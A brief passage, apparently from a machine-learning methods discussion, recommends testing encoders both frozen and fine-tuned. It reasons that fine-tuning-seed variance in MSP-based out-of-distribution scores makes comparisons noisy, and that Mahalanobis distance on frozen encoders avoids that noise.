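Each encoder should be tested frozen as well as fine-tuned. If results vary across fine-tuning seeds as much as Szyc and colleagues found for MSP, training ten classifiers per encoder would leave a standard error of about 5 points on the difference between two encoders. Using Mahalanobis distance on the frozen encoders avoids that noise, leaving only the variation between pretraining runs.
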